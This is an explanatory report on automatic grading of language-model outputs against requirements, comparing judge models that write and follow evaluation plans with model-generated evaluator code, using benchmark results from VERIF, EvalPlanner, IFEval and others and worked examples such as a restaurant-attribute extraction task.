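# Grading LLM outputs against a requirement: written evaluation plans and generated evaluator code

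## Two ways to have a model grade an output

In automatic grading, software rather than a person decides whether a language model's output meets a requirement. Developers use it to compare versions of a model and to filter answers before training on them. The grader is often a language model too, and it can work in two ways. It can write a grading plan in ordinary language and then follow it to a verdict, or it can write a short program that computes the verdict without using the model again.

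### Judge models

Automatic graders are still judged against human ratings, but those are slow and expensive to collect. The older automatic alternative is a formula such as BLEU or ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences that an output shares with a reference text. Shared wording is a poor guide to quality when a task has many good answers. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) compared several such scores with human ratings of news summaries. The best of three ROUGE variants had an average rank correlation of 0.205 with the human ratings, where 1 would mean an identical ordering and 0 no relation. GPT-4, given written criteria, reached 0.514.

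Hand-written rules do not help much either when a task is open-ended. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) thought it extremely difficult to write a program that could assess answers to requests such as writing a travel blog post about Hawaii. They used strong LLMs (large language models) to assess the answers instead, and called the approach "LLM-as-a-judge". GPT-4's choices between two answers matched those of human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters matched one another.

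A judge model is a language model that reads an output and gives a verdict on it. The verdict can be a score, a yes or no, a choice between two outputs or a selection from several options (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2024). The survey formally defines the verdict as text the model generates as a continuation of the material under evaluation plus a context, usually a prompt template. A small change to the prompt can therefore change the verdict.

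### One output against a requirement, or the better of two

Choosing the better of two outputs is a different task from grading one output against a requirement, such as "under 200 words, in a friendly tone". If one output runs to 250 words and another to 400, a judge model may sensibly prefer the shorter one, even though both break the limit. LLMBar is an existing collection of output pairs with one preferred output in each. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, found it unreliable for testing graders of instruction following, because a preferred output could violate a constraint while the other satisfied all of them. They built their own collection of 820 labelled outputs instead.

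Zheng and colleagues noted early on that both formats have practical drawbacks. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so comparing ten models takes 45 pairings per question and comparing a hundred takes 4,950. Single grading can miss subtle differences between outputs, and absolute scores tend to shift when the judge model changes. Still, when there is a definite requirement, users want to know whether an output meets it, and single grading checks that.

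A grader that checks outputs against a requirement can make two kinds of error. A false pass accepts an output that violates the requirement, and a false fail rejects one that meets it. (Many papers call these "false positives" and "false negatives".) One kind can be much more common than the other. Su and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, produced 347 false passes and only 2 false fails on their 820 outputs when given a plain prompt. It accepted about four in five of the 429 outputs that violated their instructions. The outputs it wrongly accepted typically had the right topic and tone but the wrong number of words, which GPT-4.1 tended to estimate instead of counting. Its overall accuracy of 57.4% doesn't show this imbalance because accuracy counts both kinds of error together.

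Other judge models tend to fail outputs that should pass. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes an audit of GPT-5-Pro as a checker of instruction following. Human reviewers found that all 20 outputs they checked met the explicit instructions, so every disagreement with GPT-5-Pro was a false fail. The prompt had asked GPT-5-Pro for conservative judgements, which may explain much of its tendency to give false fails.

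### A small extraction task

In *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) train a judge model to plan its grading. One task from the paper is a convenient test case. The user supplies a short text describing The Phoenix, a French pub that has a low customer rating, is child friendly, costs more than 30 dollars and stands in the riverside area near the Crowne Plaza Hotel. The user asks for two attributes of the restaurant, name and eatType, in the form "attribute1[value1], attribute2[value2], ...", and wants only the result, without analysis.

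Response A is "Name[The Phoenix], eatType[pub]" followed by two more attributes in the same style, a location ("Riverside area near Crowne Plaza Hotel") and a priceRange ("More than 30 dollars"). Response B is only "Name[The Phoenix], eatType[pub]".

### The evaluation plan and the evaluator function

Most requirements contain several checks, which are parts that can be graded separately. For example, "Under 200 words, in a friendly tone" contains two. The word limit is a hard check, which a program can decide exactly. The tone is a semantic check, because it depends on meaning.

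An evaluation plan is a list of grading steps that a judge model writes in ordinary language before it gives a verdict. For the friendly note, the steps might be to count the words and compare the total with 200, then consider whether the wording is warm or merely polite. The judge model then follows the plan itself, and its reasoning as it applies the steps to a particular output is called the plan execution. A developer can reuse one plan for a thousand outputs, but the judge model has to interpret "warm" each time and may not apply the same standard to every output. It may also estimate the number of words instead of counting them.

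An evaluator function is a program, written by a model, that takes an output and returns a verdict or score without further model calls. Here the model does its interpreting once, while it writes the code. It has to settle whether a hyphenated compound is one word or two and whether a heading counts towards the limit, and from then on the computer applies those decisions to every output. Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala (2025), in *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked GPT-4o for exactly this: its evaluation logic as Python code that returns a number, which they could store and run locally. (Some of their programs call small trained classifiers, for instance to detect hate speech, so they are borderline cases of the definition.)

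A little notation makes the difference plain. Write *r* for the requirement, *o* for an output, *v* for the verdict and *M* for the model. With a plan *z*, the procedure is:

- once: *z* = *M*(*r*)
- for every output: *v* = *M*(*r*, *z*, *o*)

With a function *f*, it is:

- once: *f* = *M*(*r*)
- for every output: *v* = *f*(*o*)

Grading a thousand outputs takes 1,001 calls to the model with a plan and one call with a function. With a plan, *M*'s variability and mistakes can affect every verdict. They can affect a function only while *M* is writing it, but any mistake in the code recurs wherever the faulty line applies.

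Semantic checks are awkward to write as a function, because code has to test something computable. A model writing a tone check may use a proxy, such as the presence of "thanks" or an exclamation mark. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, give an example of a proxy failing. They wanted to know whether small models stick to a correct answer when a user objects. One easy test is whether the correct answer still appears in the reply, but "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" contains "Mars" and so passes. When they had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge the replies instead, 134 of 772 labels changed for one model and 170 of 792 for the other. An obvious response is to use code for the hard checks and a judge model for the semantic ones, which makes a hybrid evaluator.

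### Where the two approaches come from

Both lines of work took shape in 2023. For written criteria, Liu and colleagues defined a quality such as coherence in a few sentences and had the model write its own "Evaluation Steps" from the definition, which were to read the article and find its key points, compare the summary with them, and assign a score from 1 to 5. They then included these steps in the prompt for every summary. Adding the steps raised GPT-4's correlation with human ratings only from 0.500 to 0.514. *LingoQA* (2023), a benchmark of questions about driving scenes, came closer to what this report calls an evaluation plan. GPT-4 received a question with one or more valid answers, proposed a strategy for evaluating new answers to that particular question, and then used the strategy to grade an answer.

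The code approach began with IFEval, a benchmark that Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. They chose its instructions because a program can check them. The benchmark has 25 types of these "verifiable instructions", including a word count, a keyword that must appear a certain number of times, a ban on commas and an output entirely in JSON, a standard data format. They spread these over 541 prompts and wrote the checking programs themselves. They left out instructions like "write with a funny tone" because they considered the standard unclear.

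The next step was to have models write the checking programs. *Self-play with Execution Feedback* (Dong, Lu et al., 2024) did this for automatically generated instructions and discarded any that code could not check. Developers still use this pipeline. For example, *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) applies it to real requests to a company's assistants. Scores on IFEval are now close to the maximum. In 2023 GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of the prompts under the strict scoring, while *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang et al., 2025) measured GPT-5 at 95.9%. According to *LIFT* (2026), a later benchmark, IFBench, uses new types of constraint to counter overfitting to the old ones.

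### Three senses of "verifiable"

Zhou and colleagues described the checks in IFEval as "simple, interpretable, and deterministic" programs. A person can read the procedure of an interpretable check, and a deterministic check always gives the same verdict on the same input. A check can have both properties and still give the wrong verdict, though readers can easily take "verifiable" to mean interpretable, deterministic and correct.

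Most people will find a plan easier to read than code, but they can't tell from the plan how the judge model will handle a step about tone. A function's code determines every verdict it returns, so a patient reader could work out any of them by hand. This helps with auditing, although a long function full of pattern matching can be too hard for even a patient reader to follow.

A function's greatest strength is repeatability. As long as the code draws no random numbers and its libraries stay the same, it always gives the same output the same verdict. Judge models come fairly close. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged each of 774 cases eight times on identical input, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases. In a smaller spot check in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a judge model called Luna judged 82 cases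 twice and gave the same verdict both times on 71. However, only the finished code is repeatable, and a developer who asks a model twice for a function may get two that disagree. Huang and colleagues collected 52 programs from GPT-4o and pooled their scores, partly because single programs were noisy.

A model or a program can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. *When Stability Fails* (2026) reports on three language models that had to pick out genes meeting a statistical threshold. Their answers hardly changed from run to run, yet some shared no genes with the reference list. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a test on legal contracts, one set of results gave a constant label on 24 of 30 targets, and three of those labels were wrong. Another set gave a constant label on 25 targets, with four wrong.

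The checkers in IFEval show the same thing for programs. One prompt asked for the character "#" at least four times, but its checker could count only the letters a to z. Another asked for the letter o at least six times, but the checker's settings required fewer than six, so it failed outputs that followed the instruction and passed those that didn't. Dong, Zhang and colleagues corrected both. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) compares a newer set of checking programs with human labels. One program had mistaken the opening line of a code block for a short title. After that was fixed, 18 of the 19 audited programs matched the human labels on every sample. The other program, which checks for at least two named sources, still wrongly failed 3 of 15 samples.

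A single line of code can cause this kind of bug. Aamir and Bin Adil used a small program to read their judge model's verdicts, and it looked for the word "CORRECT" first. Since "INCORRECT" contains "CORRECT", the program recorded every negative verdict as a positive one. Anyone could have read that line, and it gave the same result on every run. The total revealed the bug, because the program counted 190 correct answers and no incorrect ones from a model far too small for a perfect score.

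Some wrong verdicts can't be prevented by simply fixing a bug. Zhou and colleagues discuss an instruction to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts the sentence in bold, the formatting marks break an exact text match and cause a false fail. They therefore add a looser score, which repeats the check after removing the bold marks, the first line, the last line or any combination of these, and accepts the output if any version passes. The email now passes, but an output that exceeds its word limit can also pass once its first line is removed. Because of this risk, they report both the strict and loose scores.

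In all of these cases, someone could establish the right verdict by looking. It is less clear that anyone could do so for a requirement like a friendly tone. Su and colleagues point out that a verdict on a semantic constraint is always relative to the model that gave it and to that model's settings, and that people also perceive the same text differently. A "correct" verdict on such a constraint can hardly mean more than one that matches the labels of some group of people, who may disagree among themselves.

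## Splitting the requirement and deciding which parts code can check

Since one requirement can mix hard and semantic checks, a developer has to choose between a plan and a function for each check separately. Whichever kind of grader comes afterwards, the first job is to split the requirement and sort the pieces:

1. List the separate checks, one condition to a line.
2. Note how they combine. An output may have to pass all of them, any one of them, or some of them only under a condition.
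3. For each check, write down a rule. Then ask whether two careful people, with only the output and the rule in front of them, would always reach the same verdict. If they wouldn't, code can't decide the check.

### Listing and combining the checks

Researchers often have a language model draft the list and then correct it themselves. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *IF-RewardBench* for instructions with about five constraints each, and people revised every checklist by hand. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) put two useful rules in their drafting prompt for *VERIF*. The model may list only constraints that the instruction states, and it must give the scope of each one, such as whether a 300-word limit covers the whole text or one section.

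The ban on additions is easy to overlook. *CIFE* (Gunnu, Guttula and Patel, 2025), a benchmark of programming tasks, used GPT-4o-mini to extract the stated constraints and then invent others that suited the task. Inventing constraints is fine for building a difficult test, but in grading it would fail outputs for breaking demands that nobody made. The benchmark's final stage keeps only constraints that are atomic (covering one thing each), relevant and objective. A developer grading against somebody else's requirement can't filter for objectivity, because dropping "friendly" as subjective would leave part of the requirement ungraded.

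Differently worded instructions can also require the same check. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) compares instructions such as "using exactly eight words" and "Do not use more or fewer than eight words". A model may follow one and break the other, but both become "word count equals 8" in the list of checks.

Most requirements join their checks with "and". Wen and colleagues also label "chain" constraints, where one step follows another, and "selection" constraints, where a condition decides what applies. Judge models did worse on both than on simple "and" combinations. Conditions are easy to get wrong in code too. Suppose a reply must offer store credit if the order is more than 30 days old. A reply about a newer order passes whether or not it offers store credit, but an evaluator that only looks for the words "store credit" would fail a reply without them. The evaluator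 needs a separate check for the order's age, which concerns the input rather than the output.

The score also depends on how the checks are combined. Write *a*ⱼ = 1 if the output passes check *j* and 0 if it doesn't, for *n* checks. A lenient score is the share passed, (*a*₁ + … + *a*ₙ)/*n*, while a strict score is 1 only if every *a*ⱼ is 1. In CIFE, which has seven constraints per task on average, strong models satisfied over 90% of the constraints but satisfied all of them on only 39% to 66% of tasks. This is roughly what we would expect, since seven independent checks with a 90% pass rate would all pass 48% of the time.

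### A worked example

Suppose a company wants replies to customers whose orders arrived late. The requirement is "under 150 words, mentions the refund deadline, apologises without admitting fault", and the deadline is 30 June. Apologising and not admitting fault need separate checks, because a reply can apologise and admit fault, or do neither. That makes four checks, and a reply must pass all of them.

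| Check | A rule one might write | A case that causes trouble | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 150 words | Split the text at spaces, include greeting and signature, pass if the total is below 150 | None, once the rule is written | Hard |
| Mentions the refund deadline | Contains "30 June" | "Refunds are open until the last day of the month" | Semantic, but looks hard |
| Apologises | Contains "sorry" or "apologise" | "You'd be sorry to miss our summer sale" | Semantic |
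| Doesn't admit fault | No obvious rule | "We're sorry we kept you waiting" | Semantic |

"About 150 words" is a vague limit until someone chooses a tolerance. The grading prompt in *UNSPECIFIC* (2026) makes it a hard limit by allowing 10% either way, so anything from 135 to 165 words would pass.

A text search can't reliably check whether a reply mentions the deadline. Searching for "30 June" gives a false fail on the paraphrase in the table, and a false pass on a reply that mentions the date only because a sale ends then. A simple version of the two-person test could miss this, because two people who read "the last day of the month" in a reply sent in June would probably agree that it mentions the deadline. But they would agree because they understand the sentence, not because they are applying a rule about characters. A stricter version is to ask whether they could still agree if the reply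 were in a language neither of them could read. They could still count its words, but they couldn't find a paraphrased deadline.

A hard check therefore requires agreement between people, but agreement alone is not enough. In *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026), three people labeled the same sample of outputs, constraint by constraint. They agreed closely (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give), even though most of the benchmark's constraints depend on meaning.

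A developer who controls the requirement can also change it to a hard check, such as "includes the exact text '30 June'". That check would still pass the reply about the sale, but this may be acceptable if the replies follow a template.

Fault is the most difficult of the four. A lawyer and a customer service manager might disagree about whether "We're sorry we kept you waiting" admits fault, and they can't settle it until the company decides what counts as an admission. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) uses a judge model for its semantic constraints and its business and legal constraints for similar reasons, with GPT-4o-mini scoring each one from 0 to 10.

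### Checks that are hard to place

Lee and colleagues sort constraints by what a grader has to do to verify them, which gives a rough first guess at the kind of check each one needs. Code can check most constraints of the lexicon type (whether particular words or symbols appear), numeric type (counts and limits) and format type (JSON, headings, bullet lists). The other types are mostly semantic and cover the kind of text, the information it must include, faithfulness to a source, factual accuracy and style. The three types suited to code make up only about a quarter of the labels. Nearly one constraint in ten has more than one type, such as required content in a required structure, and a developer should usually split these again.

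Format is especially difficult to classify. Peng and colleagues treat it as hard in their experiment with graders, but count it as soft, their word for semantic, in their training data statistics because Python can't easily verify some formats, such as hierarchical structures. That leaves 22.3% of their constraints as hard. A single label for "format" is too coarse because code can easily test whether a text is valid JSON, but not whether its headings form a sensible hierarchy.

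Even a clearly hard check can depend on an unstated decision about interpretation. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes an audit of coded checks in which Claude Opus 4.6 re-examined samples of near misses and people confirmed the discrepancies. When a model quoted its instructions before answering, the function meant to extract its final answer took the answer tag from the quotation instead. This error affected more than 7,581 scored rows. A sentence-splitting function also mishandled JSON and tables. "At most five sentences" is a hard check for ordinary prose, but if a reply contains a table, somebody first has to decide whether a table row counts as a sentence.

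### Code against a judge model: the VERIF pilot

Peng and colleagues tested the division of labour directly in a pilot experiment published in June 2025. They used IFBench, a benchmark for testing graders that the same group had introduced in *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025). The IFBench mentioned earlier as a successor to IFEval is a different benchmark. Pyatkin et al. introduced it in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), and it uses 58 code-checkable constraints to test how well models follow instructions.

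The pilot's IFBench has 444 items. Each has an instruction with three to five constraints, a response that satisfies them all and a response that breaks at least one. Of the five constraint types, the pilot treats length, keyword and format as hard, and style and content as soft. GPT-4o wrote the constraints and the responses, and an automated procedure selected the good response, so some labels may be wrong.

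The task was to pick the better of two responses. One method ran automatically generated code for every constraint. Another used a judge model for everything. The judge was either QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from early 2025, or Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which doesn't reason at length before answering. The combined method used code for the hard constraints and QwQ-32B for the soft ones. In the table, a pair is "hard" if its worse response broke only hard constraints and "soft" if it broke only soft ones.

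| Method | Hard (%) | Soft (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 60.6 | 13.2 | 48.6 |
| QwQ-32B only | 31.5 | 48.1 | 37.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct only | 19.7 | 45.3 | 28.6 |
| Code and QwQ-32B | 61.3 | 48.1 | 58.1 |

Code was nearly twice as accurate as QwQ-32B on the hard constraints, while QwQ-32B was more than three times as accurate as code on the soft ones. The combination roughly matched the better method on each kind of constraint, so its overall accuracy was nearly 10 points higher than that of code alone. Peng and colleagues therefore adopted the combination for training models.

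Several of these methods score well below the 50% accuracy expected from random guessing. The paper doesn't explain why, but the most likely reason is ties. If both responses pass every check, the method has no preference, and counting that as a wrong answer would push its accuracy below 50%. Code would then tie on most pairs that differ only in style, which fits its 13.2% accuracy.

The group's earlier results on the same benchmark support this explanation. *Agentic Reward Modeling* tested RewardAgent, which also ran generated code but added the score of a trained reward model. That score is a continuous number, so ties should be rare. The version built on GPT-4o mini picked the right response 75.5% of the time, but only 60.4% when a single score from a language model replaced the code. OpenAI's o3-mini, judging without code, got about 70% right. So it is possible to judge these pairs correctly,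 and the pilot's percentages probably measure how often a method detected a difference between two responses. They don't measure the accuracy of its verdicts on individual checks.

The results vary more by requirement type than the division into hard and soft suggests. Peng and colleagues report that code scored higher than QwQ-32B on keywords (76% to 36%), length (53% to 29%) and, by a smaller margin, format (39% to 29%). QwQ-32B scored higher on style (73% to 18%) and content (31% to 8%).

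They suggest that the judge did badly on keywords and length because language models are poor at counting. That may be part of the reason, but QwQ-32B did about as badly on format and content, where there is usually less to count. A general tendency to overlook violations, like the one GPT-4.1 showed in Su and colleagues' test, would explain the scores about as well. They also conclude that advanced models can "reliably" verify soft constraints, which is plausible for style but hard to reconcile with 31% on content.

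### Whether newer judge models can count

Judge models have improved since QwQ-32B, and the pattern has partly reversed. Wen and colleagues tested 22 judge models on 842 instructions, using mostly human labels. The general-purpose models usually did better on numerical and format constraints than on style or on constraints that depend on a social situation. This test used verdicts on single constraints instead of pairs, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

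LLM judges are still worse at spotting violated constraints than at confirming satisfied ones. Wen and colleagues measured both with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises missed cases and false alarms. The best judge, Gemini-3-Pro, scored 0.909 on satisfied constraints, close to the human score of 0.923, but only 0.681 on violated ones, where people scored 0.744. Switching off reasoning lowered the correlation between GLM-4.6's ranking of the responses and the human-labelled ranking from 0.422 to 0.284.

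MCJudgeBench's results are similar, although its headline accuracy is misleading because 555 of the 653 human labels are "yes". Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 85.8% of the labels, the highest share of any judge, but a grader that always answered "yes" would have matched 85.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning scored highest when "yes", "partial" and "no" counted equally, at 0.637 out of 1. The judges labelled partly satisfied constraints "yes" more often than "partial".

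Neither benchmark isolates counting, and reasoning doesn't always make models better at it. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models strings of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated between commas, and asked how many there were. They define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it usually gives the exact number. The median capacity was 50 items, the maximum was 627, and Claude Fable 5 reached 317. Across 77 models tested with reasoning on and off, the median change in capacity was zero, even though reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens.

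Words in an email are easier to count than identical items in a string. A reasoning model can write out the email word by word and number each word, but when the items are identical, it can't match a note to its place in the string. Dai and Fan found that the same models handled much longer tasks when they could write down a running value and find their place again.

*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) offers a simple model of the difference. Without reasoning, a count behaves like an estimate whose error grows with the number of items. With reasoning, it behaves like a series of steps, each with a small chance γ of going wrong, so the chance of an exact count of *N* items is about (1 − γ)ᴺ. If one step in a thousand failed, a model would count a 150-word reply correctly 86% of the time and a 1,000-word report only 37% of the time. (The real failure rate depends on the model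 and the text, and the paper cautions that a good fit doesn't prove that the steps fail independently.)

The same problem affects any exact rule that a judge model works through in text. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LogicIF*, turned programs into precise written instructions and had models carry them out without running code. GPT-5 got every test case right, including the intermediate values, for 85% of the instructions, and GPT-4.1 did so for 57%. These were difficult programs from coding competitions, and a word limit is far simpler. Still, a judge model without tools has a good chance of applying an exact rule correctly but is less reliable than a program. If the judge runs code to count the words, then code is deciding the check.

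### When a check ends up in the wrong group

Giving a semantic check to code produces a proxy, like the search for "30 June". This is a risk when a model does the sorting. For example, the sorting prompt in *VERIF* lists "presence of specific keywords" among the things simple rules can decide, and a model could easily mistake "mentions the refund deadline" for a keyword check. Su and colleagues also found that a small model put some constraints in the wrong group.

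Strict instructions can lead a judge model to make the same mistake. The grading prompt in *UNSPECIFIC* requires the judge to support every pass with a quotation and to fail anything that needs inference. A judge following it might reject "the last day of the month" because working out the date takes a small inference.

A judge model given a hard check, such as whether a reply is under 150 words, estimates the result, and its errors are most likely near the limit. If its counts are off by 20 words, it will still accept a 60-word reply and reject a 400-word one, but its verdicts on replies of 148 and 152 words are close to guesses. A model told to stay under 150 words may well write replies of about that length.

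How much a wrong choice matters depends on the check. In the pilot, using code instead of QwQ-32B lost 55 percentage points on style, and using QwQ-32B instead of code lost 40 on keywords. The difference was only 10 points on format, so a wrong choice mattered least for the type that is hardest to sort. Newer judges have probably reduced the loss from leaving a hard check to a model, but a keyword search is no better at detecting an apology than it was before.

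## Having the judge write a plan and follow it

A judge model that is asked only whether an output meets the requirement has to decide for itself what to look at. An evaluation plan records those decisions before grading starts. EvalPlanner, which Saha and colleagues at Meta published in January 2025, is a well-documented system of this kind and the source of the task about the French pub. It picks the better of two responses instead of grading one, which matters a lot in that example.

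### From instruction to verdict

EvalPlanner works in three stages:

1. The model reads the user's instruction and writes a plan for grading responses to it. The plan may include a reference answer.
2. The model reads the two responses and applies the plan to them step by step.
3. It names the better response.

Write *x* for the instruction, *a* and *b* for the responses, *z* for the plan, *e* for the plan execution and *y* for the verdict. The probability of a given verdict is then

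*p*(*y* | *x*, *a*, *b*) = Σ_z Σ_e *p*(*y* | *e*, *z*, *x*, *a*, *b*) · *p*(*e* | *z*, *x*, *a*, *b*) · *p*(*z* | *x*)

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last factor is the chance that the model writes plan *z* after reading only the instruction. The middle factor is the chance that it carries out that plan in a particular way *e* once it has the responses. The first factor is the chance that it then gives verdict *y*. The sums run over all possible plans and executions because many of them can lead to the same verdict. In practice, nobody calculates these sums, and the judge writes one plan, one execution and one verdict.

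The model's accuracy depends on both the quality of its plan and how well it follows the plan. Suppose it writes a sound plan 80% of the time and a flawed one otherwise, and reaches the right verdict in 90% of cases with a sound plan and 50% with a flawed one. It is then right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% of the time. Replacing every flawed plan with a sound one would raise this to 90%, and so would following the sound plans perfectly.

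Saha and colleagues left the responses *a* and *b* out of *p*(*z* | *x*) so that the plan would contain only the method of evaluation. A model that has already read the responses could write steps that favour the one it rates higher. If it rated response A higher for its extra detail, for instance, it might add a step that checks whether a response gives full information on the restaurant.

However, this separation applies only to the training data. The trained judge receives the instruction and both responses in one prompt and writes its plan, execution and verdict in a single text. Its plan can therefore depend on the responses, although training on plans written without them should make this less likely. A developer can prevent it by having the judge write the plan in a separate call that doesn't include the responses.

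### Training on right and wrong verdicts

Saha and colleagues had no human-written plans to train on, so they judged each attempt by whether its verdict was correct. This required pairs of responses with a known better one. For general requests, a model altered the user's instruction and answered the altered version, and they used that answer as the worse response to the original. For maths problems, they paired solutions that reached the correct answer with solutions that didn't. This gave them about 22,000 pairs without human preference labels.

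For each instruction, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote 5 plans and executed each plan 8 times, 4 for each order of the two responses, giving 40 attempts. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on the attempts with correct verdicts. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a chosen text more likely relative to a rejected one. A second round of DPO used new instructions and attempts from the improved model.

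The paper says that this training improves both plans and executions. But according to its own formula for the training data, the two attempts in each pair share the same plan and differ only in what follows. DPO depends on the difference between their log-probabilities, and the plan contributes equally to both. With 1 for the chosen attempt and 2 for the rejected one, and leaving out *x*, *a* and *b*, which are the same throughout:

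[log *p*(*z*) + log *p*(*e*₁, *y*₁ | *z*)] − [log *p*(*z*) + log *p*(*e*₂, *y*₂ | *z*)] = log *p*(*e*₁, *y*₁ | *z*) − log *p*(*e*₂, *y*₂ | *z*)

The plan's term cancels in the DPO loss, so DPO never directly rewards a good plan over a bad one. Plans can still improve indirectly, because the same network writes and carries out the plan, and because the first stage of fine-tuning uses only plans that led to a correct verdict. But DPO probably trains the model mostly to carry out plans.

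### Results from early 2025

On RewardBench, a general collection of response pairs, EvalPlanner chose the better response 93.9% of the time. The untrained Llama model scored 84.0%, and the best earlier judge of a similar type scored 93.4%.

FollowBenchEval is closer to grading against a requirement. Saha and colleagues built it from 205 pairs of responses in which one satisfies every constraint in the instruction and the other doesn't. A judge gets credit for a pair only if it picks the right response in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. EvalPlanner scored 65.4%, while the untrained Llama model and Skywork-Critic, a strong specialised judge, both scored 52.2%.

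| Constraints in the instruction | EvalPlanner (%) | Untrained Llama 3.3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.3 | 55.3 |
| 2 | 73.8 | 61.9 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 48.7 |
| 4 | 61.5 | 53.8 |
| 5 | 57.6 | 45.5 |

Accuracy tends to fall as the number of constraints grows, but each row has only about 40 pairs, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

EvalPlanner scored 56.6% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, maths and code, slightly below Skywork-Critic's 57.1%. On the coding questions, it also scored slightly lower than the untrained model (42.9% against 45.2%). A likely reason is that planning to verify a solution doesn't make a judge able to do it.

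Other models soon did better. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a new judge on the same data with reinforcement learning, and it scored 69.3% on FollowBenchEval. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general reasoning model with no special training as a judge, scored 71.7% on FollowBenchEval and 68.9% on JudgeBench.

### How much the plan contributes

In smaller experiments, Saha and colleagues trained the judge on only 2,500 maths instructions and tested it on RewardBench.

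| Version of the judge | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 84.0 |
| Trained to give only a verdict | 86.2 |
| Fine-tuned on plans, executions and verdicts | 86.8 |
| The same, followed by DPO | 90.5 |

Adding written plans and executions to the fine-tuning improved accuracy by 0.6 points. With about 3,000 test pairs, a gap that small could easily be chance. DPO added 3.7 points, but no version applied DPO to ordinary reasoning without a plan, so it's unclear from the table whether the plan was necessary for this gain. Executions may have mattered more than plans. In another experiment, going from 3 plans per instruction to 5 raised accuracy from 88.8% to 89.3%, and doubling the number of executions then raised it to 90.5%.

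For a more direct comparison, Whitehouse and colleagues trained a smaller judge twice in *J1*, once with a prompt that only asked it to think and once with a prompt that asked it to write a plan and then follow it. The planning version scored 85.8% on RewardBench and the plain version 85.7%. The planning version led 50.2% to 48.3% on FollowBenchEval, a difference of about four pairs, but trailed 71.8% to 73.4% on RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads judges. The plain version often wrote criteria and reference answers anyway, so a model that has learned to reason about grading seems to gain little accuracy from a separate section labelled as a plan. The small gain that Liu and colleagues got in 2023 from adding evaluation steps to GPT-4's prompt is consistent with this.

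The form of the plan made more difference than its presence. The judge scored 86.8% with free-form plans, as shown in the table, 84.8% with plans restricted to a list of verification questions, and 83.9% with plans restricted to a list of criteria, which was no better than the untrained model. A free-form plan can include whatever the task needs. One published example asks for angle B of a triangle whose angle A is 14° and whose side AB is the diameter of a circle. The judge works out in its plan that angle B is 76°, so it then only has to compare each response with that number. This helps a lot when the answer in the plan is correct.

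### Grading the French pub

In the pub task, the user wanted the attributes name and eatType. EvalPlanner's published plan has three steps: check that the response gives both attributes, check their values against the text, and check that nothing is missing or added. Its reference answer gives the eatType as "French pub", which is probably wrong. The text uses those words, but "French" more naturally describes the food, which would be a separate attribute. Both responses give "pub" instead.

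The judge follows its reference answer and faults both responses for leaving out "French". It then chooses response B because response A adds a location and a price range. That choice is right, but only because the mistake lowers the number of steps each response passes by one, which leaves their order unchanged.

A response graded alone has to meet a fixed standard, so nothing cancels the mistake. The table shows the three steps applied to each response separately, first with the published reference answer and then with "pub".

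| Step | A, "French pub" | B, "French pub" | A, "pub" | B, "pub" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives name and eatType | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Values match the reference | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Nothing missing or added | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Verdict if all steps must pass | Fail | **Fail** | Fail | Pass |

Response B gets a false fail, and so would any other response that gave the eatType as "pub". A developer testing a model on this task might conclude that the model can't extract attributes at all.

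Comparing pairs doesn't always avoid the problem either. A third response might give "French pub" as the eatType and also add the location. It would pass two of the three steps in the published plan, as response B does. The plan has no rule for which failure is worse, so the judge has to decide.

The plan also has no step to check that the output follows the form the user asked for, "attribute1[value1], attribute2[value2], ...". The sentence "The name is The Phoenix and the eatType is French pub" would pass all three steps despite being in the wrong format. Listing the conditions one per line before writing the plan would probably have prevented this false pass.

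The judge also makes a small error in following the plan. The first step is to check whether the requested attributes are present, and response A has both. The judge nevertheless criticises response A's extra attributes at this step, and again at the third. If each criticism deducted a point, response A would lose two points for one fault.

### Missing and unwanted steps

Plans can also add requirements the user never gave. Another of EvalPlanner's published plans is for grading a Python function that separates groups of balanced parentheses. Under the plan, the function should raise an error when the parentheses are unbalanced, and one step covers readability. The instruction includes neither requirement. The plan also has a step for running the function on test inputs, which a judge model without tools can't do.

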